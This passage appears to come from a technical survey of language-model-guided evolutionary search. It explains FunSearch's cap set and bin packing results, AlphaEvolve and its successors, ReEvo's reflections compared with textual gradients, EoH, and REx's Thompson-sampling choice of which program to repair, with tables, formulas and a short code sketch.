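The temperature changes as the island fills up. If the island holds m programs,

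T = T₀ × (1 − (m mod N) / N),

with T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000. T falls in a straight line from 0.1 almost to zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. Selection starts out fairly open, narrows until it almost always takes the best cluster, and then opens again. A reset also brings T back to about 0.1, because the island then holds only one program. The table shows how often FunSearch picks the better of two clusters under these settings.

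| Programs on the island | T | Scores 0.1 apart | Scores 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 15,000 | 0.05 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 27,000 | 0.01 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |

The formula uses raw scores, so its effect depends on their scale. If the score is the size of a single set, the scores of two clusters differ by at least 1, and even at the highest temperature FunSearch picks a cluster one point below the best only about once in 22,000 draws. Exploration must then come from the islands, from differences between programs in the same cluster, and from randomness in the model's output. If the score is an average over many inputs, the differences can be much smaller, and the temperature matters more.

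After choosing a cluster, FunSearch picks one of its programs, with a mild preference for shorter ones. It scales the lengths within the cluster and applies the same exponential rule with a temperature of 1, so the shortest program is at most 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest.

### Cap sets of 512 points

FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8 it found a cap set of 512 points. The previous record, 496, came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, whereas FunSearch had no information about how to combine them.

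Only 4 of 140 runs (about 2.9%) found a set of 512 points. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (136/140)^k, which passes one half at k = 24. Four successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the number of runs needed for an even chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 90. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a run of two million programs on a related problem costs $800 to $1,400. At that price, 24 runs would cost about $19,000 to $34,000.

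FunSearch's 512-point set was still the largest known cap set in dimension 8 in November 2026, according to *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026). Holden also shows how to build it from the 112-point cap set in dimension 6. The construction, which Holden calls the reflection lift, starts with a cap set of s points that stays the same when the signs of two coordinates flip together (the digit 2 counts as −1). If c of the points have zeros in both of those coordinates, the lift produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points with two more dimensions. The 112-point set has 16 such points, so the lift gives 4 × (112 + 16) = 512 points, which form FunSearch's set in different coordinates.

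Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that their set resembled the 112-point one. Holden applied the lift to the known 236-point set in dimension 7, which has 40 points with zeros in both coordinates. This gave 4 × (236 + 40) = 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of FunSearch's set.

### The capacity bound

The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound on the capacity, because 512^(1/8) is only 2.181, less than the 2.196 from dimension 6. Mathematicians had obtained better bounds from admissible sets, which are lists of strings that describe how to join small cap sets into enormous ones. All the strings in an admissible set of this kind have the same number of nonzero digits, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. For any three strings, there must also be a position where their digits are 0,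 1 and 2, or two 0s and a nonzero digit.

FunSearch used a greedy skeleton here too, and again started from a constant function. It found a complete set of 792 strings of length 12, which raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. To make the code easier to read, the team evolved the function further with a tiny penalty for each string that it ranked highly but that did not fit into the set. They noticed that the function grouped positions 0, 4 and 8 together, along with three other groups of three positions. The set stays the same when the digits within any group are rotated. Fewer than 1% of complete sets of this size have such a symmetry, but three of the five runs succeeded, and all three produced a symmetric set.

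The team then restricted the search to symmetric sets. For strings of length 24, this leaves 7⁸ patterns (about 5.8 million) instead of 3²⁴ strings (about 282 billion). FunSearch found a complete set of 3,003 strings of length 15, which gave a bound of 2.2194, and then the partial set of 237,984 strings, which gave 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after people had read the code and changed the search.

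Later work has raised the lower bound further. *X-evolve* (2025), which uses a language model to evolve whole spaces of solutions, raised it to 2.2203 with a partial set of 1,270,863 strings of length 27. Naslund later announced 2.22175. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) proved that the capacity is greater than 2.2292. This improved on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on the previous record, but it is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

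Lu's construction allows lines inside the building blocks, which earlier constructions did not, and uses a matching condition between layers to keep lines out of the final set. It does not rely on a larger admissible set. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that any bound obtained by taking direct products of a single cap set with itself can be improved.

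### Bin packing and other problems

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual heuristics are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the bin where it leaves the least space. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores each bin. The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical lower bound, on two standard benchmark sets and on items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems.

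| Heuristic | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

If the lower bound is 2,000 bins, best fit's excess of 3.98% means it uses about 2,080 bins, while FunSearch's heuristic, at 0.68%, uses about 2,014. In contrast to the cap set runs, all ten bin packing runs beat both standard rules, first fit and best fit, with an average excess of 0.44% on 10,000 items. Part of the gap comes from tuning, because first fit and best fit are general rules, while FunSearch evolved its heuristics on items from the same distribution as the test. The heuristics did carry over to larger problems. FunSearch had evolved them on 5,000 items or, for the OR benchmarks, on problems the size of OR1, the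 smallest set.

Many of the heuristics put an item in the tightest bin only when the fit is very tight. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when two bins have 70 and 90 units free. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 20 that may never fill. FunSearch's heuristic gives the bins scores of −180,000 and −2,600, so it chooses the second and leaves a more useful gap of 40. If the first bin had only 52 units free, its score would be 44,784, and the heuristic would choose it, as best fit does.

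FunSearch also improved a result in information theory on sending messages through a noisy channel without errors. For a channel with 11 symbols arranged in a circle, where each symbol can be confused only with its neighbours, FunSearch found a set of 754 four-symbol messages that a receiver can always tell apart. The previous record was 748.

### Which parts of FunSearch mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed one component of FunSearch at a time and repeated the search for the complete admissible set of 3,003 strings. They ran each version five times, with about 2.5 million programs per run.

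| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every prompt is the user's original | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that lists all the strings in order | 0 of 5 |

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. A version that succeeded in 40% of runs would still fail all five about 8% of the time. The average size of the largest set is more informative. It was highest for the full system and much lower for the searches without a skeleton or without evolution. The evidence that using several islands helps is weaker, because the version with one island kept its clusters and still found large sets, though not complete ones.

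The team also replaced the language model with random mutation. They wrote a list of operations, such as inserting a new variable or changing an operator, and adjusted it so that mutation could reach FunSearch's best programs. Even with those programs as a guide, they repeatedly had to add missing operations by hand. After more than 50 million programs, the random search had stalled at least 240 strings short of the complete set. It did better than the team had expected, and they attribute this to the skeleton and the evolutionary process. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, didn't find the complete set in five runs either, but its sets were large enough to beat the old capacity bound.

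A conventional solver did worse than FunSearch on large cases. The team ran 1,024 copies of CP-SAT, a leading program for problems with yes-or-no variables, for at least 50 hours each. Without extra guidance, CP-SAT found the complete admissible set for length 9 but not for length 10 or more, while FunSearch reached length 12. CP-SAT reached length 11 with constraints that an expert wrote by hand, while FunSearch reached length 15 using the symmetry from its own code.

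### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), uses the same loop but relaxes almost all of FunSearch's limits.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines or specialised chips |
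| Proposals in a search | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Proposer | A small model, with no gain from larger ones | Strong models, with better results from stronger ones |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, and background such as papers |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

In each round, AlphaEvolve takes one program to improve and several others for inspiration. The proposer usually returns an edit, made up of a piece of existing code and its replacement, so it doesn't have to rewrite a long file to change a few lines. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that supplied many ideas and a slower one that supplied occasional better ones. The evaluators test each program on easy cases first and move it to harder ones only if it does well, which saves a lot of computing when a full test takes as much as 100 hours of machine time.

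AlphaEvolve's population combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type instead of only the best overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that define the types. FunSearch clusters programs by their results, but these features describe the code itself, so a short program can stay in the population even if a longer one scores higher.

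FunSearch evolves functions that build a solution from scratch, which suits problems with symmetric solutions. For many other problems, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a solution. Each program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early in a run, AlphaEvolve tended to select programs that made large gains from a poor start, and later it tended to select ones that made small corrections to a good solution.

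The best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical search program and improved it over 15 rounds of changes until it found the new method. The evaluator scored each version by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number, so a version could improve its score without setting a new record.

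AlphaEvolve improved the record for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, including a problem close to bin packing. When a data centre assigns jobs to machines, a machine can run out of memory while it still has spare processing power, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved a scoring rule of a few lines for choosing the machine. Google now uses this rule across its data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of computing resources. Another search made an important calculation in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total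 training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues repeated their matrix search with one component removed at a time, running each setting three times. Results got worse when they removed evolution, the background information in the prompt, the stronger model, or the ability to change the whole file. Unlike FunSearch, their system benefited from a stronger model, possibly because its task is larger. A small model can write many versions of a ten-line function, but redesigning a program of several hundred lines takes more skill, and the evaluations take too much compute to waste on poor proposals.

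AlphaEvolve can also get stuck. *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds* (Elsholtz and Roth, 2026) describes the problem of finding the region of largest area in a square with opposite edges joined, such that its points can be removed one by one and no removed point is the midpoint of two that remain. The best known area was 7/24, or about 0.2917. In November 2025, A. Z. Wagner, a member of the AlphaEvolve team, reported that the system had found many regions with about this area but none larger. A year later, Elsholtz and Roth reached 0.2943 by removing the points in a different order. When many different solutions reach the same value and none exceeds it, that value can look like the true maximum even if it is only a local optimum.

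Setting up a search can take people much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve, who spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and working out which scores would lead to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only when they saw the first results.

### Successors to AlphaEvolve

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems that appeared after it, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), also uses islands. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. It got strong results with models whose weights anyone can download, so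 the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

Researchers have since applied the approach to quantum computing, where evaluation is harder. An ordinary computer can simulate only small quantum circuits, so running a candidate often doesn't show whether it works at full size. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) combined evolutionary search with an independent evaluator that verifies and scores each circuit. In seven of eight tasks, the search found circuits that needed fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and fewer Toffoli gates, which are among the operations that take the most resources. In the eighth, it found a new design for a calculation in number theory, based on a classical algorithm that had been impractical on quantum computers.

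*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a search that uses proofs instead of test runs. Language model agents write quantum programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and must prove that each program is correct and what resources it needs to run. Teams of agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at organised conferences, whereas FunSearch shared only programs and scores. The agents' programs improved on earlier ones by factors of up to 1.4 for parallel search and 290 for arithmetic, and 2.5 to 11 for simulations relevant to fusion, light-driven chemical reactions and the way the body breaks down drugs. Because a proof covers every input size, such a search can score programs that no existing computer could test.

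## What do written reflections add to the search in ReEvo?

ReEvo has the model write comments on why one program scored higher than another. It puts these comments, called reflections, into later prompts. FunSearch's prompts contain earlier programs but no such comments.

### Heuristics inside solvers

Ye and colleagues have the model write one function inside an existing solver, rather than a route or a packing plan. The evaluator runs the solver with that function on a set of sample problems and averages the results.

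In ant colony optimisation, for example, simulated ants build many routes at random, favouring links that earlier good routes used and links with a high heuristic value. ReEvo evolves the function that assigns those values. In guided local search, the solver makes small changes to a route until none improves it, then penalises some of the route's links so that the search moves elsewhere. ReEvo evolves the rule that decides which links to penalise. Ye and colleagues also used ReEvo on vehicle routing, packing and the placement of noise-reducing capacitors on a chip.

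The best-known result is for guided local search, where Ye and colleagues put ReEvo's heuristic into KGLS, a strong existing solver. On random problems with 200 cities, the solver's average gap to the optimal route fell from 0.284% to 0.216%, with the same running time of 2.5 seconds per problem. If the optimal route were 1,000 km, the solver's route would be about 2.2 km longer instead of 2.8 km.

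The gains were larger where the existing rule was weaker. A neural network trained on 100 cities produced routes 52.1% too long on 1,000 cities. An adjustment written by experts reduced this to 44.1%, and ReEvo's reduced it to 29.1%. When the solver built routes one city at a time, ReEvo's rule averaged 14.6% above the best known length on 21 standard problems, compared with 16.7% for a rule from genetic programming and 25.4% for nearest neighbour.

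A run with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $0.06. For most problems, Ye and colleagues ran ReEvo three times and tested the heuristic that did best on validation problems, so the results describe the best of three runs.

### One round of the search

ReEvo starts by generating 30 heuristics, which leaves 70 of the 100 evaluations for evolution. With a population of ten, that is enough for only a few rounds. Each round has five steps.

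1. **Selection.** ReEvo draws pairs of parents at random from the heuristics that ran without errors, and skips pairs with equal scores because there would be nothing to explain.
2. **Short-term reflection.** The model receives both programs, labelled worse and better, and writes hints for a better design in fewer than 20 words.
3. **Crossover.** The proposer receives the two programs, the labels and the hints, and writes a new heuristic.
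4. **Long-term reflection.** The model merges the new hints with those from earlier rounds into a summary of fewer than 50 words.
5. **Elitist mutation.** The proposer receives the best heuristic so far and the long-term summary, and writes several new versions.

Selection explores, because only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the best heuristic if all ten scores differ. Mutation exploits, because every call rewrites the current best heuristic. Crossover does some of each, since it uses little-tried parents but the labels and hints push the child towards the better parent. The long-term summary connects exploration and exploitation by bringing lessons from random pairs into the rewriting of the best heuristic.

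ReEvo's prompts contain less information than OPRO's. They show the model two programs instead of twenty and indicate which is better, but not by how much. However, they explicitly ask the model to work out why. For some problems, the long-term summary also begins with advice from the researchers, such as setting unpromising links to zero, so part of its benefit may come from that advice.

### Is a reflection a gradient?

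Ye and colleagues call the reflections "verbal gradients", by analogy with the gradient of a smooth function. A gradient gives a direction, and a small enough step against it is guaranteed to lower the function unless the gradient is zero. For example, the gradient of x² at x = 1 is 2. A step of 0.1 × 2 leads to x = 0.8 and lowers the function from 1 to 0.64, but a step of 1.5 × 2 overshoots to x = −2, where the function is 4.

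A reflection can suggest how to change a program, but it can't guarantee an improvement, because code has no equivalent of a small enough step along a gradient. The suggested direction may also be wrong. Suppose the better of two programs squares the distances and also ignores distant cities. The language model may attribute the better score to ignoring distant cities when squaring the distances caused all of the improvement. ReEvo can detect this mistake only when the evaluator scores the child program.

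Researchers who optimise prompts use the same analogy, and Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. If written feedback worked like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers should mislead the search. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrong answer keys on three sets of hard questions and found no significant loss of accuracy, although the tests could reliably detect only large effects. Removing the answer keys altogether lowered accuracy on one of the three sets.

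In one of their runs, false feedback even helped. The feedback from a critic model stated that a logic puzzle had a definite answer when it had none. The prompt then gained an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, and accuracy rose because "unknown" was rarely the right answer in that set.

The content of the feedback can still matter a great deal. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a model designed drug-like molecules to bind to six proteins. Its average score was 9.91 with written feedback on each comparison, 8.17 when it learned only whether the new molecule was better, and 8.13 when it sampled without feedback. Shuffling the feedback between molecules gave 7.81, worse than no feedback. The written feedback contained measured chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, so it was much richer than a 20-word hint about two programs. Even so, Lee and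 colleagues write that it is "not a literal gradient" and lacks the convergence guarantees of gradient descent.

It also matters which results the model reflects on. In *STEVE* (2026), one round of prompt revision raised accuracy when the feedback came from failed cases, but sharply lowered it when the feedback came from cases the prompt already handled. ReEvo always gives the model a worse program to explain, which may protect its reflections from this problem.

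### Measuring the landscape

Ye and colleagues supported the analogy by measuring the fitness landscape, the pattern of scores across neighbouring candidates. Neighbours have similar scores on a smooth landscape, so a search can improve step by step, whereas on a rugged one a candidate's score does little to predict its neighbours' scores.

A program has no natural neighbours, so they defined the neighbours of a heuristic as the ones the model is reasonably likely to write when prompted with it. They then took random walks in which each new heuristic came from crossing the latest two, with no mutation and no selection by score. If fₜ is the score at step t of a walk with T steps and f̄ is the average, the correlation between successive scores is

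r₁ = Σ (fₜ − f̄)(fₜ₊₁ − f̄) / Σ (fₜ − f̄)²,

where the upper sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1 and the lower one to T. The correlation length is

l = −1 / ln|r₁|.

If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, it falls to about 37% after l steps. Ye and colleagues measured l with heuristics for ant colony optimisation on 50 cities.

| Version | Correlation length | Implied r₁ | Average route length on the walk |
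|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.03 | 12.08 ± 7.15 |
| With reflection | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 0.46 | 6.53 ± 0.60 |

Without reflection, successive scores were practically unrelated. Their correlation was 0.03, and forty random numbers would often show a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction by chance. With reflection, a good heuristic tended to lead to another good one. The effect faded quickly, since a correlation of 0.46 after one step implies about 0.21 after two and 0.10 after three.

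The evidence is thin because each row rests on three walks of 40 steps. With reflection, the spread of ±0.62 puts the correlation length between 0.66 and 1.90, which corresponds to r₁ between 0.22 and 0.59. The fall in average route length may be the more useful finding, since it suggests that reflection mostly kept the model from writing very poor heuristics.

### Removing parts of ReEvo

Ye and colleagues also removed one component of ReEvo at a time and evolved heuristics for ant colony optimisation on 100 cities, both with the problem described and with it disguised. The disguised prompts referred to "edge attributes" instead of distances and never mentioned cities or routes, so the model couldn't simply recall a known heuristic from its training. In this version, the reflection prompt also asked the model to infer the problem. The table shows route lengths, so lower is better.

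| Version | Problem described | Problem disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from the model | 8.64 ± 0.13 | 9.74 ± 0.54 |
| No long-term reflection | 8.61 ± 0.21 | 9.32 ± 0.71 |
| No short-term reflection | 8.46 ± 0.01 | 9.05 ± 0.83 |
| No crossover | 8.45 ± 0.02 | 9.47 ± 1.40 |
| No mutation | 8.83 ± 0.09 | 9.34 ± 0.96 |
| Full ReEvo | 8.40 ± 0.02 | 8.96 ± 0.82 |

When the prompts described the problem, full ReEvo's routes were 2.8% shorter than those from plain sampling. Short-term reflection accounted for little of this, since removing it made routes only 0.06 longer. Removing long-term reflection made them 0.21 longer, but that version's results varied by as much from run to run.

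Removing mutation caused the largest loss and left ReEvo worse than plain sampling. Without mutation, no step works on the best heuristic, and random pairing probably spread the small budget too thinly. Mutation also uses the long-term summary, so removing it makes most of the long-term reflections pointless. The table doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the loss.

The gap between ReEvo and plain sampling grew to 0.78, or 8%, when the problem was disguised. Reflection should help most here, because the model has to learn what the inputs mean from the results. But the spreads are wide. If they are standard deviations over three runs, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the 0.09 difference from removing short-term reflection could easily be chance.

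### Evolution of Heuristics

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents EoH, a system that stores each heuristic as a program together with a "thought", a few sentences on its main idea. The proposer writes the thought before the code. A thought describes one heuristic, whereas a ReEvo reflection compares two and recommends a change.

EoH also divides exploration and exploitation between its prompts. For exploration, the language model follows one of two prompts. It either writes a heuristic as different as possible from five parents, or identifies an idea that the parents share and writes a new heuristic based on it. The other three prompts are for modifying a single parent by changing its logic, adjusting its parameters or removing redundant parts. Selection favours good heuristics only mildly. The heuristic with rank r in a population of N is chosen as a parent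 with probability proportional to 1/(r + N), so with N = 20 the best is about twice as likely to be chosen as the worst.

Liu and colleagues used online bin packing to test what the thoughts contribute, running each version three times. The figures are the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds the lower bound.

| What EoH evolves | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Code only | 2.57 |
| Thoughts only, with code written afterwards for scoring | 2.13 |
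| Both in the prompt, but the model writes only a new thought, and a later call turns it into code | 0.85 |
| Thoughts and code together | 0.66 |

All three full runs beat every code-only run, which is clearer evidence for written ideas than ReEvo's ablation gives for reflections. On problems of the size used in the search, EoH's best heuristic matched FunSearch's at 0.80%, after about 2,000 model calls instead of a million.

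Ye and colleagues compared ReEvo with EoH on five disguised problems using three language models, and ReEvo found better heuristics within 100 evaluations. This budget suits ReEvo better because EoH creates five new heuristics per member of the population in each generation. With a population of ten, 100 evaluations cover about two generations of EoH, whereas Liu and colleagues ran it for twenty.

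The landscape of an EoH search also depends heavily on the problem and the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, recorded which heuristic led to which in EoH searches on six tasks. The landscapes were rugged, with many local optima of similar quality, especially for routing and packing. On a task of fitting a formula to data, 98% of candidates were far from the best. They also compared six models on the travelling salesman problem, where some produced tight clusters of related heuristics and others spread widely. ReEvo's correlation lengths come from a single problem, so they may not carry over to others.

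### Small and large budgets

The main limit, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge, is that they stopped at 100 evaluations. They warn that differences between prompting techniques may disappear with many more. Other researchers had already found that methods become nearly indistinguishable at large evaluation budgets. Ye and colleagues also doubted that the weaker open models of 2024 gained significantly from reflection.

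The ReEvo paper compares methods at equal numbers of evaluations, which also helps ReEvo. Each crossover takes one model call to reflect and another to write the code, so ReEvo makes about twice as many calls per child as a method that writes the code directly. The comparison is fair when an evaluation takes 20 minutes, but not when it takes almost no time.

Wang (2026), in *REFLEX*, ran the stricter comparison, counting every model call. REFLEX evolves controllers for simulated machines. One model writes a diagnosis from pictures of a controller's behaviour, and another uses it to repair the code. Wang compared this with a version that skips the diagnosis and uses the saved calls for more repairs. The table shows the median number of calls needed to solve each task, over ten runs with a limit of 100 calls.

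| Task | With diagnosis | Without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 13 | 28 |
| Pendulum | 20 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 24 | 43 |

The diagnoses took about 40% of the calls, but they still halved the number needed. With only 20 calls on Acrobot, however, the versions with and without diagnoses each solved six of ten runs. The diagnoses also raised the final score on Pendulum with limits of 50 and 100 calls, and on Lunar Lander with a limit of 50. With 100 calls on Lunar Lander, the final scores were similar, so the larger budget hid the benefit there, as Ye and colleagues warned it could. Removing the diagnoses also removed the pictures, so some of the gain may come from the model seeing the pictures rather than writing the diagnoses.

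### Later reflective methods

Newer systems mostly change what the model reflects on. ReEvo pairs only heuristics that ran successfully, so its reflections don't draw on crashes. *QDEvo* (2026) adds a reflection on failed programs and their error messages. *RefineEvo* (2026) compares each child with its parent and stores a lesson about whether to repeat or avoid the change. In *MeEvo* (2026), the model reviews the whole history and judges whether the search is improving steadily or has stalled.

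*ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced pairs of heuristics with groups. Some groups contain heuristics with similar code and similar results, so that the model can compare them carefully, and others mix heuristics from different families. The model works on each group over several turns and decides at each turn whether to explore or exploit. It mostly chose to exploit. Of 180 changes, 89 rewrote part of a heuristic's logic, 75 only adjusted numbers and 16 switched to a different type of algorithm.

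ReVEL had a smaller gap than ReEvo on routes of 200 cities (11.5% against 15.6%), but a larger one on 100 cities (12.6% against 11.0%). It also did worse than ReEvo on two of the nine bin packing settings. On 50 cities, removing either the groups or the repeated turns raised the gap from 9.2% to more than 17%. But when Van and colleagues changed the weight that balances similarity in results against similarity in code from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap also rose, from 9.2% to 16.0%. Because the result depends so much on this one setting, it would take more runs to tell which component matters.

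*MuEvo* compares ReEvo and EoH more independently, since it introduced neither method. It adapts both to solvers that switch between several simple heuristics, with 100 evaluations for the main search and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the proposer. ReEvo had a smaller gap than EoH on 13 of 16 test sets when each method improved a single heuristic, on 10 when they rewrote several heuristics together, and on 9 when they evolved several separately. MCTS-AHD, which organises the search as a tree, beat ReEvo on 10 of 16 test sets in the single-heuristic setting.

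MuEvo did best or tied for best on 14 of the 16. It keeps ReEvo's reflections and adds rules for dividing the budget among heuristics and for testing them together. Its ablations remove five of the added parts but never the reflections, so they show that coordination helps and do not test what the reflections contribute.

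## How does REx choose which program to repair next?

ReEvo uses extra model calls to explain why one program beat another, but it picks the pairs almost at random. REx instead uses ordinary repair prompts, and Tang and colleagues added a rule for choosing which program to put in the next prompt.

### Repair as a growing tree

A REx search starts with a problem, a set of tests and a blank program. The model writes a first attempt, and the evaluator runs the tests. The share of tests the program passes is its score h, between 0 and 1. If h is below 1, REx can prompt the model to repair the program. The prompt contains the problem, the faulty program and one randomly chosen test that it fails, with details such as the error message. It doesn't include any other attempts, even earlier repairs of the same program.

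The same prompt can give a different repair each time, and each repair can itself be repaired, so the tree of possible repairs is infinitely wide and infinitely deep. After ten failed calls, REx can repair any of the ten faulty programs or start afresh from the blank one, so it has eleven options for the next call.

### A bandit whose arms keep arriving

Tang and colleagues give a reward only when a repair passes every test, so each program has an unknown probability θ that one more repair attempt will solve the whole problem.

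Every failed repair adds an arm, so the search can never try them all, whereas a player in the ordinary bandit problem can. Peter Whittle studied such "arm-acquiring" bandits in 1981. The search also differs from the ordinary problem in that it ends at the first success. It therefore learns only from failures, which makes the mathematics easier.

The repairs form a tree, so the obvious method would be Monte Carlo tree search, known from programs that play Go. It walks down the tree from the root, at each position weighing a move's average result against how rarely it has tried the move. It then adds a new position, plays quick moves from there to the end of the game (a rollout), and uses the result to update every position on the path.

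Code repair breaks several assumptions of Monte Carlo tree search. A program has unlimited possible repairs, unlike a Go position with its limited number of legal moves, so a search that tries every child once before returning to any would never leave the first level. Estimating the value of one program with a rollout would take a long chain of model calls. REx therefore keeps a flat list of programs and compares them all at every step, without walking down a tree, running rollouts or passing results back up.

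Tang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no standard variant of tree search fits the problem without changes. The changes needed turned out to be modest. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wider or Deeper?* that an existing technique, progressive widening, already let a node's number of children grow with its number of visits. They built a tree search for this setting and dropped rollouts, since the evaluator scores each program directly.

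### From a pass rate to a probability

REx uses Thompson sampling, which needs a belief about θ for every program. Tang and colleagues express each belief as a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

and a mean of a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat and represents having no opinion. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(17, 5) is therefore the belief of someone who began with no opinion and then saw 16 successes and 4 failures.

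A new program has no successes or failures yet, so REx makes some up from its pass rate. Its prior, the belief before any repair, is

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h)),

where C is a constant that the user sets. This is equivalent to C imaginary repair attempts, of which a fraction h succeeded. With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts at Beta(17, 5).

Now suppose N real attempts to repair the program have failed. Each failure had probability 1 − θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by (1 − θ)^N:

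θ^(Ch) × (1 − θ)^(C(1−h)) × (1 − θ)^N = θ^(Ch) × (1 − θ)^(C(1−h)+N).

The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N), with mean

(1 + Ch) / (2 + C + N).

The mean starts close to the pass rate and falls towards zero as failures accumulate. The paper gives the mean's denominator as 2 + 2C + N, but the two parameters in its formula for the distribution add up to 2 + C + N. With 2C, every faulty program would start with a mean below one half. The paper also has the variance falling as 1/N³, but it should be 1/N². The variance of a Beta distribution is ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), and here the numerator grows in proportion to N and the denominator to N³. Neither error affects the search, which uses only the distribution itself.

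A blank program has no pass rate, so Tang and colleagues set both C terms to zero. The belief about it is then Beta(1, 1 + N), with mean 1/(2 + N), where N is the number of fresh starts so far.

At each step, REx draws one number from every program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. Its chance of picking a program therefore equals the probability, under current beliefs, that this program is the best choice. Nothing else is needed to make the search explore, because a program with an uncertain θ sometimes draws a high number. The whole algorithm is short:

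```
def rex(problem, C, budget):
    failures = {BLANK: 0}

    def draw(p):
        if p is BLANK:
            return sample_beta(1, 1 + failures[p])
        return sample_beta(1 + C * p.h,
                           1 + C * (1 - p.h) + failures[p])

    for call in range(budget):
        chosen = max(failures, key=draw)
        new = ask_model_to_repair(chosen, problem)
        if new.h == 1:
            return new
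        failures[chosen] += 1
        failures[new] = 0
```

The ten-line version in the paper applies the same formula to every program. Anyone who copies it has to add a special case for the blank program, because no value of h sets both C terms to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a search with C = 20 has one program that passes 80% of its tests and another that passes 60%, and REx has not yet tried to repair the 60% program. The table shows how REx's beliefs change as repairs of the 80% program fail. It leaves out the blank program and the failed repairs.

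| Failed repairs of the 80% program | Its mean | Mean of the 60% program | Chance that the 60% program has the higher draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 26% |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 52% |

After the seventh failure, the better program's mean is 17/29, or 0.586, just below the 60% program's 13/22, or 0.591. REx switches gradually, and the 60% program has some chance of being chosen from the start.

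A larger constant C makes the search greedier, because real failures then count for less relative to the imaginary attempts. The same crossover takes two failures with C = 5, four with C = 10 and 34 with C = 100.

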